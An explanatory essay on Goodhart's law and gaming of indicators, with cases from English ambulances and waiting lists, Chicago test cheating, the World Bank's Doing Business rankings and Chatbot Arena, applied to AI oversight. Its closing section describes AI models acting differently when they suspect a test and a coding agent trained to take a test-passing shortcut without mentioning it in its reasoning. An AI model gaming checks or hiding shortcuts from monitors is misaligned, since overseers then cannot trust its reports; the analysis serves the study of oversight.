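Checking a company's records can confirm that a reported number is accurate, but not that it still indicates what it did before bonuses depended on it. Suppose the invented company notices that reviewers who leave more comments on a change also miss fewer faults, so managers set a target of five comments per change. A year later, every reviewer meets the target and an outsider confirms the count, but as many faults get through as before.

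### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In 1970 the Bank published research, partly his, that found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, national income and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Banks then competed for large deposits by offering higher interest rates, and the money supply grew much faster than the old relationship predicted. Similar relationships broke down in other countries, usually worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its target.

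In a paper presented at a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The paper appears in a later collection as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a broader claim in the same decade. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. His example was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the elections, even though officials guarded elections elaborately and the census hardly at all. Campbell thought they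 were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's.

*'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities, contains the most quoted wording of this idea: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of its examples is the upper second-class degree, which distinguished less between students as more of them expected to get one.

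The three statements imply different outcomes for the comment target. On Goodhart's version, having more comments stops being associated with having fewer faults, which can happen without dishonesty or harm. On Campbell's, review itself also gets worse, perhaps because reviewers write filler in time they used to spend reading. As described earlier, the nuclear industry worried that counting manual shutdowns could do this kind of harm. Strathern's sentence leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", so it sounds as if any target ruins any measure, which is too strong.

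Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's law*, adds that authorities may tolerate manipulation of a target they have announced because they want to show that they met it. For example, a board that has promised investors more thorough code review has little incentive to check what the review comments say.

### Selecting the best score also selects noise

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, often occurring together, that can make a measure diverge from the goal behind it. They acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

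The simplest mechanism, selection on noise, operates even if nobody changes their behaviour. Let a team's score be M = G + ε, where G is its true quality and ε is independent random error, all measured from the average. If both follow normal curves, then

expected G for a team scoring M = M × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(ε)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a team that scores 4 above average has an expected quality only 2 above average. The reason is symmetry. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of an unusually high score.

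Suppose the invented company plants 21 known problems in each review team's queue. The teams' true detection rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 21 cases, luck adds a standard deviation of about 10 points (√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 21)), so it accounts for about half the variance in scores. A team that catches 19 of the 21 scores 90%, but the best estimate of its true rate is about 80%, halfway between its score and the average. If the company had planted 84 cases, luck would add only 5 points, and the best estimate for a team scoring 90% would be 86%.

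The top-scoring team is still the best choice on this evidence, but it would be a mistake to rely on its 90% score, for example by telling the board that the team meets a required catch rate of 90%. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, calls it the easiest of the four to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Both are right, because moving each score towards the average, as in the example, gives a realistic expectation but can't show which high-scoring teams were good and which were lucky.

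### Extreme values and mistaken causes

Pressure on an indicator can also push it outside the range in which anyone has tested it. Suppose the company finds that reviewers judge flags more accurately the sooner they get to them, with 68% accuracy after 24 hours and 90% after two. That is a gain of one percentage point per hour, so a manager who extrapolates to five minutes expects 92%. But nobody can read a long agent record in five minutes, and reviewers who tried might do little better than guess.

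Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this problem. In one, a simple rule may fit the ordinary range well but fail beyond it, as a straight line can fit only part of a curve. In the other, the process itself may change at some point, for instance when overloaded reviewers stop reading flags and start approving them in batches. Measuring instruments can have such limits too, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between noise and extreme values to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extreme values as harder to anticipate. The company could collect ten times as much data on delays between two and 24 hours and still learn nothing about five-minute delays.

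The comment target also failed because the company mistook a correlation for a cause. Reviewers who understood the code wrote more comments and caught more faults, but requiring comments did not improve their understanding. Before the target existed, the company could probably have used comment counts to choose who should review its riskiest changes, because selecting people for a trait doesn't change how the trait relates to their ability, whereas requiring everyone to display it does.

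*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language model training. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. An automated scorer can then learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores produces longer answers that are no better.

The same thing can happen to managers who have made no mistake about causes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a wind-speed model to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, if a company sends its hardest changes to the reviewer with the lowest fault rate, that reviewer's fault rate will probably rise, because the old rate, though correct, was based on easier work.

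### Deliberate manipulation

The fourth mechanism involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. A vendor of monitoring software might learn that a company will buy whichever product flags the most cases in a public test set, and tune its product to those cases. The company never offered the vendor a reward for high scores, but the vendor wants the sale. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of case the closest to Campbell's law.

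In other cases the reward itself creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the invented company paid engineers for every harmful change they reported, an engineer could have an agent write harmful changes and then report them, which would raise the number of problems caught by creating more problems.

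Collecting more data of the same kind reduces noise, but it does little to correct the results of a vendor who has already seen the test. A company whose indicator is becoming less accurate therefore needs to know the cause before it pays for a larger sample.

### Rewarding reviews and losing care

Many people who work to a target have several duties and limited time, and they spend more of that time on the duty the target measures, without manipulating anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard economic model of this situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

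Let r be the effort a reviewer puts into completing reviews and c the effort put into care. The company can count completed reviews but can't observe care, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of r. The reviewer's personal cost of working, C, depends only on total effort. Leaving out the fixed wage, the reviewer chooses r and c to maximise

α·r − C(r + c).

If the reviewer moves an hour from care to completing reviews, total hours and therefore the cost stay the same, but the reviewer's pay rises by α. With any bonus above zero, the reviewer gains by moving every hour, so care falls to zero. Without a bonus, the reviewer gains nothing by moving hours and is willing to divide them as the company asks.

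Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because work becomes unpleasant only beyond some limit. If a review done without care is worthless, any bonus leaves the company with nothing of value, while a flat wage gives it some careful reviews. The flat wage is then best even if the company can count reviews perfectly and the reviewer doesn't mind an uncertain income.

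Real reviewers would probably still take some care, but the damage can be large. The following figures are for one reviewer's eight-hour day, assuming one change in 40 is harmful.

| | Flat wage | Bonus per review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per review | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reviews completed | 24 | 80 |
| Harmful changes among them | 0.6 | 2 |
| Share of those that the reviewer catches | 80% | 15% |
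| Harmful changes caught | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Harmful changes approved | 0.12 | 1.70 |

The indicator more than triples, and the reviewer catches fewer harmful changes and approves 14 times as many.

A more general version of the model allows for partial competition between the tasks. Suppose each extra unit of effort on completing reviews displaces k units of care. If a unit of the first is worth B₁ to the company and a unit of care is worth B₂, the company gains B₁ − k·B₂ from each extra unit that the bonus brings about. The best bonus turns out to be

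α = (B₁ − k·B₂) ÷ (1 + R),

where R is zero or more, and increases with the noise in the measure and the reviewer's dislike of risk. Noise therefore weakens the best bonus but can't make it disappear. Competition between tasks can. If care is worth three times as much as completing reviews and k is 0.2, then B₁ − k·B₂ is 40% of B₁, and a weak bonus is best. If k is 0.5, the result is negative. The company would ideally pay people to finish fewer reviews, and if it can't do that, it should pay no bonus at all.

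In the model, strong rewards can be safe when one task makes the other easier. For example, reviewers who have to write down what a change does may find it easier to check the change carefully. Then k is negative, and the best bonus is larger than it would be if the tasks were unrelated. Strong rewards can also work if the company measures quality as well as quantity. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often check quality closely.

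Their evidence comes from ordinary contracts. Home renovation contracts rarely include incentives to finish on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, and commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention that homeowners often change the design midway, which could make a deadline clause useless. In the fast-food chains they discuss, franchise owners kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay. These patterns fit the model, but they are a weak test of it because the model was partly an attempt to explain such patterns.

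The most important assumption for AI oversight is that reviewers take care without a bonus. If they would approve everything out of habit on a flat wage, removing the bonus would achieve little.

Occasional checks on quality change the incentives, but perhaps not enough. In a model of academic peer review, You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, let a researcher put a share e of their effort into sound work and the rest into looking good. A share q of papers gets a real check, and reviewers judge the others partly by appearance. The researcher maximises

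f(e) + (1 − q)·γ·(1 − e),

where f(e) is the return on sound work and γ is the return on appearance when nobody checks. Code reviewers who can either read changes or merely look thorough face a similar choice. If f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 2.5, they put 88% of their effort into reading when the company checks 90% of their work, and 50% when it checks 60%. At 20% they stop reading altogether, even though the company still checks one review in five.

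Scores might not reveal this. In the same model, if the error in appearance-based scores has a quarter of the variance of true quality, scores still correlate with quality at 0.93 when reviewers check only 20% of papers. The correlation can stay high while all of the work gets worse, because it measures only whether better work gets higher scores. You and colleagues present no data on how researchers divide their effort, so the model shows only that such a collapse could happen unnoticed.

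### Why effort gathers around a pass mark

Many targets have a pass mark, and improvements count only if they cross it. The invented company's rule is that reviewers should decide 95% of serious flags within 24 hours. A flag open for 23 hours therefore takes priority over a new one, even if the new one is more dangerous. A flag open for 25 hours already counts as late, so the figure is the same whether somebody handles it today or next month.

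The same thing happens between teams. Suppose a manager has ten spare days of reviewers' time, and each day adds one percentage point to the result of whichever team gets it. Three teams stand at 60%, 93% and 97%. The third team already meets the 95% target, and the second would reach it with two days. The first would only reach 70% with all ten days, and would still be red because red means below 80%. Going by the dashboard, the manager has no reason to help the first team, although 40% of its serious flags wait more than a day.

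Pass marks often leave a trace in the records. Suppose reviewers have 24 hours to decide on each flag. If the deadline had no effect, they would make about as many decisions in the hour before it as in the hour after. If the log shows 60 decisions before and four after, they are working to the deadline. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because deadlines are meant to make people hurry. It would be more worrying if reviewers dismissed 98% of flags in that last hour and 70% at other times, because that would probably mean they were clearing flags without examining them.

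### Three ways to reach 95%

Suppose the company has 100 serious flags in one month and reviewers decide 80 of them in time. The next month there are another 100 flags, and the share decided in time rises from 80% to 95%. Staff could have produced this increase in quite different ways.

| What staff did | Calculation | Is the figure true? | Where it would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spent less time on minor flags and decided 95 serious ones in time | 95 ÷ 100 | Yes | A growing backlog of minor flags, or fewer planted problems caught among them |
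| Relabelled 16 of the 20 late flags as minor | 80 ÷ 84 | Only under the new labels | A drop in the share of flags labelled serious |
| Entered false decision times for 15 late flags | 95 ÷ 100 | No | A mismatch with log-in records or the monitor's own log |

The board may have wanted this honest shift in effort, since the purpose of a target is to move effort. If the minor flags were mostly false alarms, the shift improved oversight. But if the company's monitor often labels serious attacks as minor, the shift may have made oversight worse, even though everyone followed the rules. Blaming the reviewers would make little sense, because they did what the target rewarded.

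Changing what counts is harder to judge. Some of the 16 relabelled flags might really have been minor, and companies have good reasons to improve a poor definition. It helps to ask whether staff also looked for mislabelled flags among the 80 on-time ones, and whether the company recalculated earlier months under the new rule. If staff reviewed only the late flags, each correction could only raise the figure. Campbell described a version of this in American police forces, some of which did not record crimes until they had solved them.

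False entries are misconduct, and a company can discipline people for them. But if it looks only for false entries, it will miss the other two, which probably occur more often because they carry less personal risk.

### When optimising a proxy still helps

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of targeting a measure depends on how often very large errors occur, whereas Strathern's wording would make almost any target self-defeating. Statisticians call the part of a distribution that contains extreme values its tail. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal curve, these values become rare very quickly, while in a heavy-tailed one, a single value can be larger than all the others combined. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from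 a strong form, in which it is harmful.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend this to errors that depend on true quality and add a benign form. They imagine selecting only cases that score above a cut-off, then raising the cut-off without limit.

| Form | What happens to true quality as the cut-off rises | One situation that produces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
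| None | It rises towards its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed quality, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | It rises towards its maximum, but the score tells less and less about differences among the selected cases | Both follow normal curves, and quality varies more than error |
| Weak | It levels off below its maximum | Light-tailed quality, independent heavy-tailed error |
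| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Light-tailed quality, and heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where quality is lowest |

The earlier example, in which a score of 4 meant an expected quality of 2, behaves like the benign form. A score of 8 would mean an expected quality of 4, so choosing teams with higher scores keeps raising expected quality. But the score is less accurate for ranking the top teams. If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all teams but only about 0.27 among teams that score more than 4. A company could safely use such a score to find a group of good teams, but would be unwise to give the first-placed team a much larger bonus than the fifth.

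With heavy-tailed error, an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, doubling a high cut-off reduces expected quality to about a quarter or an eighth of its previous value, depending on the shape of the tail. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because of how the example links error to quality.

Normal curves don't guarantee a good result either. For normal quality and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that expected quality rises with the cut-off at a rate of

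(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of error and c is their covariance, which is negative if worse teams tend to have more flattering errors. They require a to be larger than b, which ensures that the rate is positive. Suppose instead that a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, perhaps because weak teams put more work into looking good. The rate is then −0.25, so a team that scores 4 above average has an expected quality 1 below average. Choosing the top scorers would be worse than choosing at random.

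Oversight indicators are often percentages, which can't rise without limit, so these results don't apply to them literally. A similar problem can occur at 100%. Suppose 2% of a large company's teams really decide every serious flag in time, while another 4% have faulty logs that show 100% whatever they do. Two thirds of the perfect scores then come from faulty logs, so a manager who rewards perfect scores will mostly reward the teams with that fault.

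A company can't easily tell which form it faces, because it sees the score but not the true quality or the error. It could estimate both by examining a sample of cases much more thoroughly than usual, but the estimate would reflect how people behaved at the time. Majka and El-Mhamdi's models don't include people who react to being measured. If the company measures the errors in March and ties bonuses to the score in April, staff have a new reason to create errors in their own favour, and the March estimate may no longer hold.

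## What happened when indicators were enforced in hospitals, schools and rankings?

Each year between 2001 and 2005, the English government rated hospitals, and later ambulance services and the rest of the National Health Service (NHS), from zero to three stars and published the results. The ratings depended mostly on meeting a few key targets. In the first year, 12 hospitals got no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. The rest of the UK had a similar health service without the ratings, so researchers could compare it with England to see how people behave when their jobs depend on indicators.

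### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

One target, dating from 1996, required ambulance services to reach 75% of "category A" calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. Only 3 of 32 met it in the year before star ratings covered ambulance services. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did.

Part of this improvement was false. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, a regulator, found that staff at one service had "corrected" late response times to under eight minutes. They then examined individual response times from every English service. In accurate records, the number of responses declines gradually as times get longer. At some services, the number peaked just before eight minutes and then dropped sharply. For these services, the inspectors fitted a line to the numbers between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it through the next minute, and compared this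 prediction with the recorded numbers. In most cases where they judged the break significant, the recorded number fell outside the 95% range for the prediction.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that about a third of services had altered times. One service had peaks at every minute because its recording system was poor and staff rounded many of the times to the nearest minute.

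The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6% (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so most of the improvement was probably real. But a small false gain can still decide whether a service passes. A service that really improved from 57% to 71% and gained another six points from corrections would report 77% and appear to meet a target that it had missed.

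The inspectors' test would not have detected a service that started the clock a minute late on every call, because all its times would shift without leaving a break at eight minutes. Services disagreed about when to start the clock. They also decided for themselves which calls were category A, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

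The practice continued after it was exposed. Auditors found that control room staff at the Wiltshire service had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

Still, comparisons with countries and calls that the ratings didn't cover suggest that services did respond faster. Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and its ambulances reached only about half of category A calls in time between 2001 and 2004. The Welsh government responded by lowering the target, first to 65% and then to 60%. In England, the ratings included no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and response times for those calls barely improved. Services also changed how they worked. Essex, for example, bought new vehicles and changed its staffing to suit the target.

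It is less clear whether more patients survived. The government justified the target by estimating that meeting it could save as many as 1,800 lives a year, but Bevan and Hamblin doubt that faster recorded times brought a matching benefit. Some ambulance staff complained that a response counted as a failure if they arrived just after eight minutes, even when they saved the patient.

### Did hospital patients wait less?

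The official figures for planned hospital treatment improved even more. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the number of patients waiting more than 12 months fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. Bevan had helped to develop the star ratings while working for the regulator. The paper cites spot checks at 55 NHS organisations, which found reporting errors but not enough to undermine the national trend. Earlier checks at 41 organisations had found deliberate misreporting at three.

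Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England's improvement with the change in Scotland, which had waiting-time guarantees but didn't threaten managers' jobs. They subtracted Scotland's change from England's, a method called difference-in-differences, to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique.

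The published figures were not comparable because Scotland left out some patients, including those who had postponed treatment and those whose cases it considered low priority. In December 2002, the excluded patients made up 28% of everyone waiting. Propper and colleagues therefore made three comparisons, one of which used hospital discharge records that neither government used to check targets.

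| Data | Over 6 months | Over 9 months | Over 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discharge records | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Waiting lists, with Scotland's published exclusions | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Waiting lists, with Scotland's excluded patients added back | 9.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

Each figure is the number of percentage points by which the share of long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The discharge records are the most persuasive, because managers had less reason to distort them. They show that the share of English patients waiting over six months fell from about 27% in 1997–98 to 18% in 2003–04, while Scotland's rose from 16% to just under 18%. England started with a larger share of long waits, so it may have had more room to improve. It also hired more staff, and adjusting for staff numbers reduced one estimate for six-month waits from 6.1 points to 3.7. The remaining difference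 combines the effects of targets, sanctions and closer attention to individual hospitals, which the study can't separate.

Discharge records also miss some waiting, because they measure it only from the decision to admit the patient. A hospital could shorten the recorded wait by delaying that decision. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) describes a study by Marques and colleagues, which found that official waits fell sharply between 2006 and 2009 but total waiting time in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer having tests and consultations before joining the list. The study covers later years, so it doesn't overturn the comparison with Scotland, but the same thing could have happened earlier.

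Some of the gains also harmed patients in ways that the targets did not measure. An eye department in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 people were estimated to have lost their sight over two years. Emergency departments officially dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported waits that short. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, and some cancelled operations during the measurement period.

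It is hard to tell how common such harm was. *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research suggesting that hospitals met the targets by treating patients who had waited longest ahead of more urgent cases. However, OHE (2016), a British health economics research group, describes a follow-up to the comparison with Scotland that found no decline in quality. The follow-up measured quality by deaths and readmissions, which would not have included the patients in Bristol who went blind.

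The studies of gaming and the studies of waiting times are compatible. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because no one had audited the data systematically. Propper and colleagues partially checked this, and their results indicate that a substantial part was genuine. The targets probably reduced long waits, although the official figures exaggerated the benefit and left out some of the harm.

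### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

In 1996 Chicago raised the stakes of a multiple-choice test its schools had used for years. It put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and began holding back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Teachers could raise scores by teaching better or by changing pupils' answers after the test.

The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for the second kind of improvement in *Rotten Apples* (2003), using answers from pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000. They gave each class two scores. The first measured whether results rose unusually fast in one year and then failed to keep rising. If g is the class's percentile rank for its gain this year, written as a fraction, and h is its rank for the same pupils' gain next year, the score is

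g² + (1 − h)².

An average class scores 0.5. A class whose gain ranks at the 98th percentile this year and the 3rd percentile next year scores 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. A good teacher might also produce a large gain, but pupils who had really learned more should keep most of it.

The second score measured strange patterns in the answers. For example, several pupils might give the same run of answers to consecutive questions, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher who fills in the same block of answers on many papers produces both patterns.

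Neither score proves cheating, since some honest classes will have odd results by chance. But without cheating, the two scores should be almost unrelated, so only about 5% of the classes in the top 5% for strange answers should also be in the top 5% for strange gains. Jacob and Levitt found far more overlap than that, and used the excess to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of classes each year. The estimate is a minimum because the method misses subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

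Cheating was more common in classes that had done badly the year before, and it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In 2002 the school system retested about 120 classes under close supervision, which let Jacob and Levitt check their method. The retest included some classes that the method had flagged and others chosen for comparison. Scores in the flagged classes fell by more than a year's worth of learning on average, while scores in the comparison classes stayed about the same.

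Most teachers did not cheat in this way, and the policy may still have improved teaching. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) found that reading and mathematics scores rose sharply after 1996, compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did not improve on a separate state test that had no consequences for them. Much of the gain seems to have come from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from greater effort, a weaker result than the shorter waits in England.

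### Pressure on the people who measure

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easily a company could do things like register, get credit and pay taxes. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. Bank staff, not governments, produced the rankings from answers they collected from local lawyers, accountants and other experts, but some of the results were still wrong.

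Staff reported irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank suspended publication that August. Its own review, published in December, found problems in four countries' data. China should have ranked 85th instead of 78th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th. Correcting the United Arab Emirates' data did not change its rank.

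The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In 2021, WilmerHale found that staff had revised China's data under pressure from senior staff in the president's office and from the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. When the data were revised, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. She had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. WilmerHale also found that staff had changed data so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the country that had improved most. The Bank discontinued the report on the day it published WilmerHale's findings.

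China had also ranked 78th the year before, so the changes concealed a fall and the published ranking showed no suspicious jump. The methods that exposed the ambulance services and the Chicago teachers detect unusual patterns in the data, so they would probably have missed this. It came to light because staff who knew about the changes reported them.

### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. Users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. A high rank brings a company publicity and customers.

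Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests. Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and published a score only for the version they released, so a developer could choose the one with the best score. In a smaller sample, collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private models that Meta was testing just before it released Llama 4. They acknowledge that many of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

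They submitted two identical copies of one model to show how much luck could matter. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objects in *Our response* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from the noise.

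The size of the benefit is harder to establish. If the versions' scores follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, choosing the best of 10 versions adds about 1.5σ, the best of 20 about 1.9σ, the best of 27 about 2.0σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ. The last column below shows the result of working backwards from each published estimate with these figures. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) based its figure on a sample of 4,676 contests, analysed in three ways.

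| Source | Versions tested | Expected gain | Implied σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues, summary of simulation | 10 | About 100 points | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 points | 27 |
| *Hidden Measurement Error* | 27 | 32 to 56 points | 16 to 28 |
| Arena | 50 | About 11 points | 5 |

The first two rows are inconsistent, since testing fewer versions can't double the gain in the same simulation. Arena also notes that Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate assumes 3,000 votes per model, and with that many votes luck alone would produce a σ of about 5. The third estimate would also be lower with the number of votes models typically have at launch. The 100-point figure is therefore probably much too high as an estimate of luck.

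Real versions also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is a legitimate use of a test. Arena argues that the advantage from luck disappears as new votes come in after release, while any lasting gain reflects a model that voters prefer. But voters' preferences are only a proxy for usefulness. In April 2025 Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Arena then added the version the public could download. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address developers' ability to test dozens of models and hide all but the best.

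Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that models first tested anonymously began to receive a "preliminary" label in September 2025. The label stays until enough new votes arrive after release. Under Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers who get a score before release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

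Arena has not adopted the main recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those from private tests. It also has not set a fixed limit on how many versions can be tested at a time, which Singh and colleagues wanted and suggested should be three. The later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions and withdraw them. New votes can correct a published score that was high by luck, but readers still can't see how many versions were tested to get it.

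Small differences in rank may mean little even without private testing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different leaderboard, which used fixed test questions. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing. In one of the other three, the lead would no longer be convincing if the higher-ranked model's developer had privately tried three or more versions.

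### What the cases share

| Case | What was at stake | Who could influence the figure | How the problem came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambulances | Managers' jobs and public ratings | Staff who recorded the times | Inspectors analysed individual calls; staff later reported more |
| Chicago schools | Probation for schools, promotion for pupils | Teachers who handled the answer sheets | Economists analysed individual answers |
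| *Doing Business* | Countries' reputations and the Bank's relations with them | Bank staff and their superiors | Staff reported it |
| Chatbot Arena | Publicity and customers | Developers who chose which model to release | A competitor's researchers collected data |

All four cases had high stakes and few independent checks. Only the ambulance services reported their own results in the ordinary sense, though Chicago's teachers had similar control over the answer sheets. The ambulance services and the Chicago schools had a sharp pass mark. The two rankings had none, but each place in a ranking can act as a small threshold, and less than one point out of 100 separated China's 78th place from 85th.

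In each of these cases, someone with an interest in the result could act after seeing it. Ambulance staff knew which calls were late, teachers knew which answers were wrong, Bank officials saw a draft ranking, and AI developers saw their private scores. These cases can't show how often gaming occurs, because researchers tend to write about the places where they found it.

### How far the cases apply to AI oversight

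The ambulance case most resembles a target for reviewing flags quickly. The invented company also has a deadline, a disputed category ("serious") and staff who record their own times. It could look for the same break at the deadline, but with far fewer cases. If unaltered records would show an average of two decisions in the hour after the deadline, there is still a 14% chance of seeing none. The good results from England apply less well because waiting itself harmed patients, so a shorter wait helped them even if nothing else improved. A faster review of an agent's work does little good if the reviewer misses the problem.

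A company that plants problems to test its review team could use Chicago's method to check the results. A team that catches the hardest problems but misses easy ones may have seen the list in advance. Retesting the team on new problems would show whether its skill is real, much as the supervised retest did in Chicago. With only a few dozen planted problems, though, an odd pattern could easily be due to chance.

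Selective reporting, as on the AI leaderboard, could happen with almost any test of a safeguard. Suppose a company tests ten monitors on 100 planted harmful changes and reports only the best result. If each monitor actually detects 70% of harmful changes, the best result will be about 77% on average. Outsiders therefore need to know about the other nine results, and the company needs to test the monitor it chose on new cases.

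The World Bank case probably applies most directly to AI companies, where safety staff usually work for the executives who decide when to launch a product. An executive could influence results without falsifying anything, by having staff recheck only the unwelcome ones. The published figure might then look the same as last year's, as China's rank did. Outsiders would have no reason to ask questions unless they could compare the published figure with the first draft.

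## Can AI systems distort the indicators used to watch them?

The hospital managers, teachers and officials in those cases knew which result they wanted, but an AI system can distort an indicator without wanting any result or intending to deceive. If training rewards a good score, the model gradually learns whatever produces that score. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, so that the result no longer describes ordinary use. "Suspects" here means only that a test appears as a possibility in the model's written reasoning or in a reading of its internal state.

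### Rewarding silence by accident

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. Suppose the invented company trains its coding agent to fix bugs. Honest fixes pass the automatic check 60% of the time, while a shortcut meant to satisfy the check without fixing the bug passes 90% of the time. Each pass earns one point. To discourage shortcuts, the company subtracts half a point whenever the agent's written reasoning mentions one.

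| What the agent does | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Fixes the bug honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 |

The penalty makes an openly discussed shortcut earn less reward than honest work, as the company intended. But a shortcut that goes unmentioned earns the most. Some attempts will happen to use the shortcut without mentioning it in the reasoning, and training will make such attempts more common.

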